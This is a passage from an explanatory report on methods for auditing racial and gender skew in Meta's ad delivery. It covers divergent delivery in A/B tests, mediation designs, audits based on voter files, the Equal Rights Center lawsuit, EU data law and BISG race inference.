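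A looser and more useful condition is that, among viewers of the same race, which picture a person saw is unrelated to how that person would have responded to either picture. This holds if race is the only trait that affects both delivery and liking, or if the auditor can also control for every other such trait. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) sets out a similar requirement for studies of how a treatment works. The auditor also needs each picture to have been shown to some viewers of each race, and needs separate like rates for each race.

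Braun and Schwartz give an example with two invented types of user, Poets and Quants, and two ads, Words and Numbers. Per 100 viewers, Words produces 12 extra responses from Poets and 31 from Quants, while Numbers produces 8 and 29, so Words does better with both types. But if Quants make up 42% of the people who see Words and 74% of those who see Numbers, Words produces 20.0 extra responses per 100 viewers overall and Numbers produces 23.5, which makes Numbers appear better. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

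If the report listed Poets and Quants separately, the advertiser would see Words ahead in both rows and avoid the mistake. A breakdown by race would not correct it if race were unrelated to being a Poet. Braun and Schwartz concede that they might have been able to correct the Detroit results by re-weighting if Meta had chosen viewers by gender alone, but they doubt that it did, because Meta's predictions use far more than demographics.

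Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough*, used internal Facebook data to test how much adjusting for measured traits can correct for differences in who is shown an ad. They first measured ads' effects using 663 experiments with randomised control groups. They then ignored the control groups and compared people who had seen each ad with people who were eligible but had not seen it, adjusting for more than 5,000 features of each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely the user was to respond. For outcomes such as page views, the experiments gave a median lift of 29%, while the better of two adjustment methods gave 83%. For outcomes such as purchases, the figures were 5% and 24%.

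Controlling for 5,000 features was not enough to isolate the effect of seeing an ad. That is probably a harder problem than comparing two ads, because people who see an ad may differ more from people who don't than the viewers of two ads differ from each other. Still, controlling for race alone is unlikely to be enough when comparing two ads.

### How far apart the audiences are

Burtch and colleagues measured divergent delivery on a scale that no outsider could match. Three of the five researchers work full-time for Meta and a fourth works there part-time. They compared Meta's A/B tests with its Lift tests, in which a random control group goes through the same auctions but Meta removes the ad just before it would appear. A Lift test therefore compares seeing an ad with not seeing it, among people selected in the same way.

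For each test, they calculated how much the groups differed on 86 user features. They divided each difference by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies between people, to get a *standardised difference*. Researchers often treat a standardised difference of 0.2 or more as meaningful. Only 0.16% of the differences exceeded 0.2 in 3,204 Lift tests, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

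For a trait shared by half the viewers, a standardised difference of 0.2 is a gap of 10 percentage points, such as 55% Black viewers for one ad and 45% for the other. If the like rates of viewers with and without the trait also differed by 10 points, the difference in audiences would bias the comparison by one point. In the wedding photographs, cropping the light-skinned pictures changed the share of women among viewers by a standardised difference of about 1.1, far beyond the threshold.

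Fourteen of the 86 features are familiar, such as gender, age band, language and number of friends. The other 72 make up an *embedding*, a numerical summary of each user that Meta uses to rank ads. Across all the A/B tests, 13.7% of the differences in familiar features exceeded 0.2, compared with 24.0% of those in the embedding.

The embedding matters to an auditor because likes and clicks can reflect race, class and politics, which are not among the 14 familiar features. The Special Ad Audiences tests showed that Facebook's models could largely reproduce the racial make-up of a list without using demographic fields. An imbalance in the embedding is therefore a sign that the audiences may differ in race, even when they match on age and gender. An auditor can't tell from the imbalance how much they differ, because none of the 72 numbers represents race alone. A trait that depends slightly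 on many of the numbers could even be less balanced than any one of them. If all 72 numbers were unrelated to one another and each differed by only 0.05, a trait that depended equally on all of them could differ by 0.42.

A demographic check can be especially misleading in a careful test. Burtch and colleagues looked at 612 A/B tests in which both ads had the same target audience, budget and bidding, and the goal was awareness (exposure rather than clicks or sales). Only 1.3% of the differences in familiar features exceeded 0.2, compared with 5.7% of the differences in the embedding. Among 20,865 similarly matched tests that aimed for engagement, the goal Sehgal and Svirsky chose, 27.6% of all differences exceeded 0.2.

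### Whether an auditor can turn it off

Burtch and colleagues reply to critics that divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform with the audience Meta finds for it, and an A/B test measures this. The divergence is a problem only for someone who wants to measure the effect of the ad's content alone, and Burtch and colleagues argue that the right settings can reduce the divergence.

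Both ads have the same settings for target audience, budget, bids and schedule. Each ad is a still image shown in one fixed place, such as the Facebook news feed. The advertiser asks Meta to reach as many people as possible, about once each, rather than to seek likes or clicks.

Hardly anyone advertises this way. Burtch and colleagues filtered the 181,890 tests for the main settings and were left with three, which had about 360,000 viewers in total. No difference in those three exceeded 0.2. A search of the previous two years found 17 more tests. In those, about 3% of the embedding differences exceeded the threshold, and none of the familiar ones did. The ads in eight of the 17 had clearly different click rates, so the balance cannot be explained only by testing ads that performed alike. A five-ad test that Burtch ran with a colleague was also balanced.

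Braun and Schwartz dismissed claims that settings can ensure balance as "at best, conjecture", citing an earlier test that optimized for reach and still had unequal audiences. Burtch and colleagues blame that imbalance on automatic placement, which lets Meta choose whether an ad appears on Facebook or Instagram. Their 21 tests are decent evidence that the settings can work, but weaker evidence that they would work for pictures of people of different races, which have produced some of the largest skews on record.

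Burtch and colleagues suggest a warning sign that outsiders can use, based on the *t-statistic*, a difference divided by its standard error. In the 612 awareness tests, hidden features began to show more imbalance than chance would produce once any t-statistic for age or gender exceeded 1.5, though staying below 1.5 does not guarantee balance. The audiences of the two uncropped wedding photographs differed by only about four percentage points in their share of women, but even that difference has a t-statistic of about 8.

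In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to test how the comments under a Facebook post affect other people's responses. Besides using most of the recommended settings, they bought enough advertising to reach nearly everyone in each target audience, by their most cautious estimate more than 95%. If almost every eligible person sees the ad, Meta has little room to choose who does, and the random split should balance race along with everything else. They could check only age and gender, but both matched closely across the four versions, with men making up 52.2% to 52.5% of viewers.

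The 72 ads cost about $150 each, or roughly $11,000 in total, which a university could afford. The bigger drawback was how few people responded. Only about 0.02% of the million people reached reacted, commented or shared, or around 50 people for each version, whereas 22% of viewers liked the wedding ads. An auditor who stops Meta from looking for responsive people gets few responses to study and also suppresses the selection that an audit of the platform is meant to measure.

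### Splitting the effect in three arms

To separate the effect of an ad from that of its audience, an auditor would need response rates for every combination of ad and audience. The table for the Words and Numbers example gives these rates as responses per 100 viewers.

| Ad shown | Audience picked for Words | Audience picked for Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Numbers | 16.8 | 23.5 |

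In an A/B test, the advertiser sees only the 20.0 and the 23.5. The difference of +3.5 is the *total effect* of replacing Words with Numbers. If she could show Words to the audience picked for Numbers, she would find that the change of audience alone adds 6.1 responses. This is the *indirect effect*, which comes from delivery. Changing the ad from Words to Numbers while keeping that audience then subtracts 2.6 responses, which is the *direct effect*. The total effect is the sum of the indirect and direct effects.

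In *Algorithm or Creative*, Pal and Susarla (2026) tested a phrase aimed at women. To supply the missing combination, they included a third version of the ad in which Meta's delivery system received the phrase but viewers did not see it.

1. In the first arm, viewers saw a generic ad, and the phrase appeared nowhere.
2. In the second, viewers saw the same generic ad, but the phrase was in the ad's *metadata*, the information attached to an ad that Meta's system can read and users can't see.
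3. In the third, the phrase was in the metadata and the visible text included "Women applicants encouraged."

The second arm minus the first gives the indirect effect, and the third minus the second gives the direct effect. This design doesn't require a regression or a list of every trait that affects both delivery and response, but it does require three assumptions. Meta must assign users to the arms at random. The arm must affect the outcome only through the ad people see and how Meta delivers it. Meta must also deliver the second arm the same way it delivers the third.

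Pal and Susarla ran the ads on Facebook for a week, with about 33,600 impressions in each arm. Women received 34.49% of the impressions in the first arm, 36.56% in the second and 35.86% in the third. The published effect estimates, which differ slightly from the differences between these raw shares, are +2.07 percentage points through the algorithm, −0.68 through the visible text and +1.39 in total.

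They conclude that the algorithm accounts for about three quarters of the movement, and that an ordinary A/B test would understate its role. The data can't support this, because the three estimates have standard errors of about 2 points and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. A smaller run with a lower bid gave even less precise estimates of −0.83, +4.08 and +3.26. The experiment would need roughly six times as much data to detect an effect of 2 points reliably.

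The estimated direct effect of −0.68 is also hard to interpret. If Meta delivered the second and third arms in the same way, as the design assumes, their audiences would have the same share of women and the direct effect on that share would be zero. Pal and Susarla acknowledge this, and suggest that responses to the visible text changed how Meta delivered the third arm during the week. The figure is either noise or a sign that the third assumption failed, and it does not measure how viewers felt about the text.

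Clicks would be a better measure of that, but the three arms received only about 24, 33 and 29. Pal and Susarla calculate that 99% of the change in click rate between the first two arms arose within groups of the same age and gender. They take this to mean that Meta had picked different individuals within each group. This would fit the embedding results, but the change is only nine clicks.

### Using the design for race

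Even without race data, the design could help an auditor who wants to study how viewers respond to a picture. She would compare like rates in the second and third arms, using the likes that Meta reports. She would not need to know anyone's race, provided that the two audiences had the same racial make-up. Pal and Susarla describe the assumption of equal delivery as verifiable, but an outsider can verify it only for age, gender and place, and would have to assume it for race.

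To test whether Meta shows an ad to fewer Black users, an auditor would need the race of the viewers in each arm, because race is now part of the outcome. *Discrimination through optimization* inferred race from viewers' locations, using lists of voters whose race was on record and whose region indicated their race. An auditor could run all three arms on such an audience. Sample size might be less of an obstacle than it was for Pal and Susarla, since Kaplan and colleagues' stock photographs shifted the Black share of viewers by 17.5 percentage points.

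The second arm would be harder to build. An auditor can put a phrase in metadata, but if Meta's system responds to the photograph itself, she has to show people one picture while the system processes another. She might lay the second picture over the first too faintly for anyone to notice, but she would then have to show that Meta delivered this ad as it would deliver the second picture alone.

### Which effect a claim needs

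An advertiser who wants to know what it will cost to picture darker-skinned models needs the total effect. The effect on her budget is the same whether likes fell because viewers reacted badly or because Meta showed the ad to a less enthusiastic audience.

Showing that viewers are prejudiced requires the direct effect, which is the difference in how the same people would respond to different pictures. This effect can depend on who those people are. In the example, replacing Words with Numbers reduces responses by 2.6 in the audience picked for Numbers and by 3.2 in the audience picked for Words. A direct effect measured among people Meta selected for a wedding ad may therefore not hold for Meta's other users.

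To show that the platform treats racial groups differently, an auditor must isolate the effect of delivery on the race of an ad's viewers, rather than on their likes. Delivery can raise the like rate without changing the racial mix, for example by finding more people with wedding plans, and it can also change the racial mix without changing the like rate. Even a clear effect of delivery on the racial mix would reflect other advertisers' bids as well as Meta's predictions.

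Researchers who know their participants' race can partly isolate the effect by studying ads with no targeting. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examined ads that advertisers had left open to all American adults, so the advertisers' choice of audience could not explain who saw them. Scam ads still went disproportionately to Hispanic participants.

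## Audits built on people whose race is on record

Some American states ask people for their race when they register to vote, and publish the answers. An auditor can use these records to build a target audience of people whose race she knows. She has to find out which of them saw her ad, but the platform gives her only totals. *Discrimination through optimization* described a way to do this in 2019, using the platform's breakdown of viewers by place.

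### Reading race from the location column

The researchers used North Carolina's register of about 7.6 million voters, 93% of whom are listed as Black or white. The register also includes names, addresses and often phone numbers, which Facebook can match to accounts. The researchers divided the state's most populous television markets into two sets. One set was Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and the other was Charlotte, Greensboro and the two Greenville markets.

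They then uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the first set and 400,000 Black voters from the second. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, they counted a white viewer, and if it reported someone in Charlotte, they counted a Black one.

Race and region match exactly in a list like this, so if people in Charlotte are more interested in renting luxury flats, the difference will look racial. The researchers therefore made a second list, with no voters in common with the first, that took Black voters from the Raleigh set and white voters from the Charlotte set. Running the ads on both lists separates the effect of race from the effect of region.

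About 10% of viewers were outside all of these areas, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved. The researchers had to leave these viewers out because their location didn't indicate their race.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Facebook shows an ad for college A to a more heavily Black audience than it does an ad for college B. She uploads a list of 15,000 Black voters from areas around Raleigh and 15,000 white voters from areas around Charlotte, then runs both ads at the same time with the same budget. Each ad reaches 2,200 people, and she drops the 200 who are outside both regions. She then repeats the test with new voters and the regions swapped.

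| Round | Home of the Black voters | Ad | Viewers in Raleigh areas | Viewers in Charlotte areas | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raleigh | A | 1,080 | 920 | 54% |
| 1 | Raleigh | B | 920 | 1,080 | 46% |
| 2 | Charlotte | A | 820 | 1,180 | 59% |
| 2 | Charlotte | B | 1,060 | 940 | 47% |

The skew is 8 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second. If region affects Black and white voters equally, the racial skew is the average, 10 points. Each round differs from that average by 2 points because ad A does better around Charlotte, which lowers the estimate in the first round, when the Charlotte viewers are white, and raises it in the second, when they are Black.

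To check that a gap is not just chance, auditors divide it by its standard error:

*Z* = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*(A) + 1/*n*(B))]

Here *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the Black shares of the two audiences, *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of viewers, and *p* is the Black share of both audiences combined. In the first round, *p* is 50%, the standard error is 1.58 points, and *Z* is about 5.1. In the second round, *Z* is 7.6. If Facebook delivered both ads alike, *Z* would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The averaged skew of 10 points has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The formula treats the viewers as independent, which is not quite right if some people saw both ads, and only Facebook knows how many did.

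The auditor still can't work out what fraction of eligible Black users saw either ad, because Facebook does not disclose how many of the people on her list it matched to accounts. If it matched 9,000 of the Black voters and 6,000 of the white ones, ad A reached 12% of the Black users and 15% of the white users in the first round, even though most of its viewers were Black.

The unequal match rates don't affect the comparison between the ads. With those rates, a Black user was 0.78 times as likely as a white user to see ad A and 0.57 times as likely to see ad B. With equal match rates, the two ratios would be 1.17 and 0.85. In both cases, the ratio for ad A is 1.38 times the ratio for ad B. The auditor can therefore say that Facebook favoured Black users more for ad A than for ad B, but she can't say whether it favoured them for either ad alone.

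### Why one ad is not enough

A single ad's audience can be very uneven for reasons other than discrimination. In the 2019 housing tests, an ad with generic text that linked to Google's home page reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, although the lists were half Black and half white. More of the Black voters may have had accounts that matched the lists.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a single Facebook ad in 191 countries, with no second ad for comparison. The ad read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and was open to all adults. Men saw it 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times. The gap was widest in the prime working years, ages 25 to 44, when men saw the ad 38% more often than women did.

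The researchers then tried to rule out possible causes. A shortage of women on Facebook was unlikely, because women use it at least as much as men. The gap was also no larger in countries where women had less education or fewer rights, which was evidence against the idea that Facebook's system had learned local prejudice. However, the data on women's position covered fewer than half of the countries.

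They favoured price as the explanation. Facebook's suggested bids, which averaged 45 cents, were about 5 cents higher for women, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44 and those over 55. Other advertisers, such as shops selling household goods, seem to have been outbidding the careers ad for women's attention. The careers ad cost the same 12 cents a click for men and women, but this is consistent with the explanation because its bid was capped at 20 cents in most countries, so it would have lost the more expensive auctions.

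Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive". They are more confident in ruling out the explanation that Facebook expected women to click less, since women who saw the ad clicked slightly more often than men (0.17% against 0.13%). But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the click rate covers only the women Facebook chose. If Facebook showed the ad to the most interested women but was less selective with men, the women who saw it could click more even if women in general were less interested.

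Running a second ad at the same time with the same bids, perhaps for a general careers site, would have helped explain why the STEM ad reached so few women. If the second ad had reached just as few, price would be the likely cause. If it had reached more, the subject of the STEM ad would have been part of the reason.

*Discrimination through optimization* confirmed that an ad's budget affects who sees it. The same ad, run with daily budgets from $1 to $50, reached an audience that was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. Auditors therefore now run ads in pairs, at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. Both ads compete with the same advertisers for the same people online, so any difference in who sees them must come from how the platform treats their content.

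Even pairing ads does not completely remove the effect of price. If Facebook expects one ad to get few clicks from anyone, that ad scores lower in every auction and may win mostly the cheap ones. Its audience would then include more of whichever group costs less to reach, even if Facebook predicted no difference in interest between groups. Facebook's scoring would still have caused the skew, but the skew would not show that the scoring relied on a stereotype about race or sex.

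### Lumberjacks, taxi drivers and luxury rentals

The 2019 study first tested its method on ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 45% white for a general list, 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. Few people would object to these differences in music ads, but the audiences for job ads differed in a similar way.

They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, for 24 hours. The audience for the lumber ads was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for the taxi ads was 75% Black. The audience for the janitor ads was over 75% Black and over 65% women. Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, so a few would differ by chance, but most of the differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

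The job ads, unlike the housing ads, never ran with the regions swapped. They ran on a single larger list of about 900,000 white voters from the Raleigh set and 892,000 Black voters from the Charlotte set. If people around Wilmington are more interested in forestry than people in Charlotte, the method would have recorded this as a racial difference. Region is unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as the one between lumber and taxi ads, but it could explain some of it.

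The researchers ran every housing ad on both 800,000-voter lists. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. This range is narrower than for the job ads, but the evidence that race caused the differences is stronger.

The researchers also tested whether Facebook's ad delivery depended on viewers' clicks or on the pictures themselves. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data stayed in the file. In a test open to all American users, the audience was nearly 60% men for ads with the masculine pictures and about 45% men for ads with the feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Viewers couldn't respond to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been sorting the images automatically. The test covered only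 gender, though the same process could plausibly affect race.

### Two jobs that need the same skills

A platform could defend the lumberjack result by arguing that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. American employment law lets advertisers prefer people with genuine occupational qualifications, so a skew that reflects qualifications may be legal. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* addressed this in 2021 by pairing jobs that require similar skills at companies with different proportions of men and women.

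One pair of ads was for driving jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The study reports that men are 98% of Domino's drivers and women are more than half of Instacart's, though the Domino's figure comes from a British pay report and the ads ran in North Carolina. If a platform shows the Instacart ad to more women than the Domino's ad, differences in who can drive are a weak justification. Another pair was for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, where women hold about 14% and 35% of technical jobs. The third was for jobs selling cars and selling jewellery.

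The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, when the ads were set to reach people likely to apply, all nine runs had a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. When the researchers instead set the ads to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but was still significant in seven of nine runs, so the advertiser's choice of goal was not the whole cause.

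On LinkedIn, the researchers used county to identify viewers' gender, drawing men from one half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other. Only one of nine runs showed a significant skew, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. That run is weak evidence, because nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The null result also calls for caution. LinkedIn's delivery was clearly less skewed than Facebook's, but the samples were too small to establish that it had no skew. LinkedIn hides the count for any county with fewer than three viewers, which removed 31% to 44% of the impressions in the runs for which the paper gives a breakdown. In one run, women accounted for 233 of the 474 impressions that the researchers could classify for the Domino's ad (49.2%) and 232 of 426 for the Instacart ad (54.5%). The gap of 5.3 points is in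 the expected direction, but *Z* is only 1.59, and the margin of error is about 6.5 points.

Pairing also works for race if an auditor can find two employers with similar jobs and racially different staff. The same team used colleges instead of employers.

### Ads for real colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, compared for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have historically marketed heavily to racial minorities, often with poor results for the students. The researchers looked for colleges that admit most applicants, offer part-time degrees online and advertise on Meta.

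| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | 79% | Colorado State | 7% |
| American InterContinental | 29% | Fort Hays State | 2% |
| Monroe | 42% | Arizona State | 7% |

Each test used 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina and a budget of $50 per ad. The researchers first made the ads as alike as possible. The headlines differed only in the college's name, and each ad showed a picture of a campus or logo. They ran each pair of ads on one list and then on a list with the regions swapped. The for-profit college's ad had the larger share of Black viewers in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. The exception was one run of the pair with American InterContinental, which has the smallest share of Black students of the three for-profit colleges.

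The gaps grew when the researchers used the colleges' own ads. Among the ads that showed faces, most from for-profit colleges showed Black people and most from public colleges showed white people, so the researchers chose ads that followed this pattern. Because Kaplan and colleagues had found that the race of the person pictured can by itself change who sees an ad, these runs measure the combined effect of the college and the picture. They better reflect what happens when colleges advertise, but make it harder to tell how Meta treats the college alone.

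The same applies to a further test of three colleges that the government had sued or fined over their marketing. One was DeVry, whose ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. All three colleges' ads reached a larger share of Black viewers than the ads they were compared with, and two of the differences were statistically significant.

The colleges in each pair may not be equivalent. DeVry admits 44% of applicants and Colorado State 98%. Black users may also be more likely to know a Strayer graduate or to have seen Strayer's ads before. The education study acknowledges that family ties and familiarity with a college could matter, but argues that a fair system should deliver both ads alike regardless of a college's ranking. People who think ads should follow interest will reject that view of fairness. The study gives strong evidence that Meta's delivery was racially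 skewed, but it can't separate bias in Meta's predictions from a real difference in how familiar or attractive the colleges were.

### The lawsuit over college ads

Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a plaintiff can challenge a practice without proving intent if it harms one racial group more than another, and the defendant then has to justify the practice. Evidence of a skew can therefore help in court even when its cause is unclear.

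The Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), filed in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, accuses Meta of steering ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black people and ads for public colleges to white people. The Center's lawyers cite research with the same finding in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. According to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, the Center sued on 11 February 2025 under the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, and the court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July.

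Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the judge called the claims "archetypal" discrimination. The court held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would be both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Brody is not a neutral source, because he used to lead the legal team that developed the case.

A ruling of this kind decides only whether the accusations would break the law if true. The judge did not rule on whether Meta steers ads by race or on the quality of the education study, and the case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025. The plaintiffs also still have to connect the study to users in the District, because the researchers tested voters in North Carolina and Florida.

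According to Brody, Meta argues that it gives people the ads most relevant to them. He responds with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 case about segregated railway dining in which the Supreme Court held that low average demand from Black passengers did not excuse refusing service to one of them. By this reasoning, each user is entitled to individual treatment, so it would not matter if Black users did click more on ads from for-profit colleges. If courts accept the argument, it will matter much less whether the paired colleges are equally attractive to both groups.

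The Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022, and the settlement led to the Variance Reduction System. That system does not cover education ads, which is partly why the researchers chose to study college ads.

### Who is missing from the lists

Only a few states, mostly in the South, record voters' race, so this method can't easily test how a platform treats users in California or New York. The audits also cover only Black and white voters. North Carolina has too few registered voters of other races for lists of this size, and fewer than 1% of the Black and white voters in the 2019 data gave their ethnicity as Hispanic. Voter records also omit people who are under 18, are not citizens or never registered.

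Platforms then match only some of the people on a list. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names in the 2021 study, and Facebook does not disclose its match rate. Pairing the ads keeps the comparison valid if Black and white voters match at different rates, but the matched people may still be atypical. For example, someone whose account has the same name, postcode and phone number as the voter file has probably not moved recently.

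Inferring race from location also produces errors. Facebook's report shows when a viewer is outside both regions, but not when a Black voter from Raleigh has moved to Charlotte, where the auditor counts her as white. Such errors usually make the two audiences look more alike than they are. Swapping the regions doesn't fix them, because people move in both directions.

The education study used whole states instead of television areas, and region made a large difference to its results. In one test, the audience for the for-profit ad was 52% Black when the Black voters came from one state and 70% Black when they came from the other. The researchers suspect that people in Florida and North Carolina use Meta's platforms differently. Comparing the two ads still has some value because the public college's ad ran under the same conditions, but running only one ad on one list would have badly misled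 an auditor.

The voter file doesn't record income, education or occupation. Black and white voters in North Carolina differ in all of these on average, so a platform that sorted people purely by class could produce a racial skew. An auditor can measure whether Black users saw fewer of the ads without considering class, but must consider it to explain why.

### Asking people directly

The alternative to a public file is to ask users for their race. LinkedIn invites members in the United States to state theirs on a voluntary form. In 2022 Instagram began inviting some American users to answer a survey run by YouGov, a polling company. The design split the encrypted answers among outside institutions so Meta could measure differences between groups without seeing any one person's answer.

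Self-reported race is the best measure for the people who give it, and it can cover groups that voter lists miss. But people who distrust a platform are less likely to answer, and they may be the ones it treats worst. The platform also controls who can use the answers, so an outsider who buys ads still gets a report that doesn't break down viewers by race.

Outside researchers can instead recruit their own volunteers and also ask them about income and education. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* used 132 participants who shared the ads they saw. Such a panel shows what people see in their ordinary feeds, including ads the researchers would not have thought to buy. But it is far too small to study a single ad, because if an ad reaches one in a thousand eligible users, probably none of the 132 participants will see it. Researchers therefore have to group ads into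 broad categories such as scams, which makes it harder than in a paired test to hold content, budget and timing equal.

### What European law allows

The North Carolina method would be hard to copy in Europe, where electoral registers do not generally record race. According to the education study, using voter files might need further thought where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, applies.

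Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with listed exceptions. One is explicit consent, which can allow a volunteer panel to operate lawfully. Another covers research, but only where EU or national law provides for it and sets safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so the ban still applies if a company guesses people's ethnicity instead of asking.

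Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process sensitive data, but only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The Act counts systems for placing targeted job ads as high-risk, so the permission could cover some of the software that these audits test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

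Article 10(5) is of little direct help to an outside auditor. The provider may use the data but may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. A platform could test its own job ads by race under this rule and publish the results, but it could not give an outside auditor the underlying records to check.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives outsiders a better way to get data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain unpublished data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including harm to the right to non-discrimination. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In principle, a researcher could request records of which users saw each ad, information that no advertiser's report contains.

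Those records would include race only if the platform had it, and the same Act gives platforms a reason not to by forbidding them to target ads using profiles based on sensitive traits. A researcher could instead recruit volunteers, record their ethnicity with their consent, and ask the platform for their delivery records. She would no longer need to infer race from where people live, but her results would again depend on who volunteers.

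## Inferring race from names, addresses and online behaviour

Voter files in New York and Ohio list names and addresses but not race, so an auditor there must infer race to build the lists of Black and white voters that the North Carolina tests relied on. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta uses BISG to check its housing ads for racial skew. Facebook's former "ethnic affinity" labels relied instead on what people did on the site.

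### How BISG works

BISG combines two sets of figures from the US census. One is a list that gives, for each surname, the share of its bearers who are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American or multiracial. The other counts the members of each group in each neighbourhood. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) sets out the calculation:

1. Look up P(*r*|*s*), the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*.
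2. For each group, divide the number of members who live in neighbourhood *g* by the group's total number in the country. This is P(*g*|*r*), the chance that a member of the group lives there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives P(*r*|*s*,*g*) ∝ P(*r*|*s*) × P(*g*|*r*), where *r* is race, *s* is surname, *g* is address and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first estimate is based on the surname and is then revised using the address.

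The table gives the probability that someone with a certain surname is Black in two invented neighbourhoods. Half the people with this surname are Black and half are white. The country has 40 million Black and 200 million white people, which is roughly the US population if we ignore other groups.

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 2,000 | 200 |
| White residents | 1,000 | 4,000 |
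| Black people who live there, per million in the country | 50 | 5 |
| White people who live there, per million in the country | 5 | 20 |
| Probability of being Black | 50 ÷ (50 + 5) = 91% | 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20% |

The surname shares are equal, so they cancel out. Neighbourhood 2 is less than 5% Black, but the estimate is 20% because a Black person in this country is five times as likely as a white person to have the surname.

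The address matters less when a surname is distinctive. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the BISG probabilities for someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403, in Santa Monica, California, as 81% Hispanic, 13% white, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.2% Black. If Diaz moved to a place where the ratio of Hispanic to non-Hispanic residents was ten times as high, the Hispanic probability would rise to about 98%. Diaz would be labelled Hispanic in both places, whereas the label for the surname whose bearers are half Black and half white is different in each neighbourhood.

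Auditors can use areas of different sizes. According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, ZIP codes provide most of the gain in accuracy, but the much smaller census blocks give the best results. A common extension, BIFSG, also multiplies by the chance that a member of each group has the person's first name.

### Where surname and place are related

The second step uses where members of a racial group live, regardless of surname. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, or P(*g*|*r*,*s*) = P(*g*|*r*). Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that this contradicts common experience, since people often live near their relatives.

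BISG's broad racial categories make the problem worse. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. Lee is a surname among Korean, Chinese, white and Black Americans. For someone named Lee in Fort Lee, BISG would revise its estimate using the share of all Asian Americans who live there, which is lower than the share of Korean Americans who do. It would therefore underestimate the chance that the person is Asian.

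To measure the error caused by the assumption alone, Greengard and Gelman calculated both inputs from Florida's voter file and then applied BISG to the same voters. The inputs were exactly right for these voters, so any error had to come from the assumption. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least a quarter in 40%.

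In practice, the inputs are also imperfect. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer surnames. When Greengard and Gelman used census-based inputs for Florida in 2020, BISG overestimated the state's Asian and Pacific Islander voters by more than 25% and its Native American voters by more than 100%. They reduced the average error from 10% to 4% by adjusting the probabilities to match known totals, including the number of voters with each surname in each county.

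### Accuracy by group

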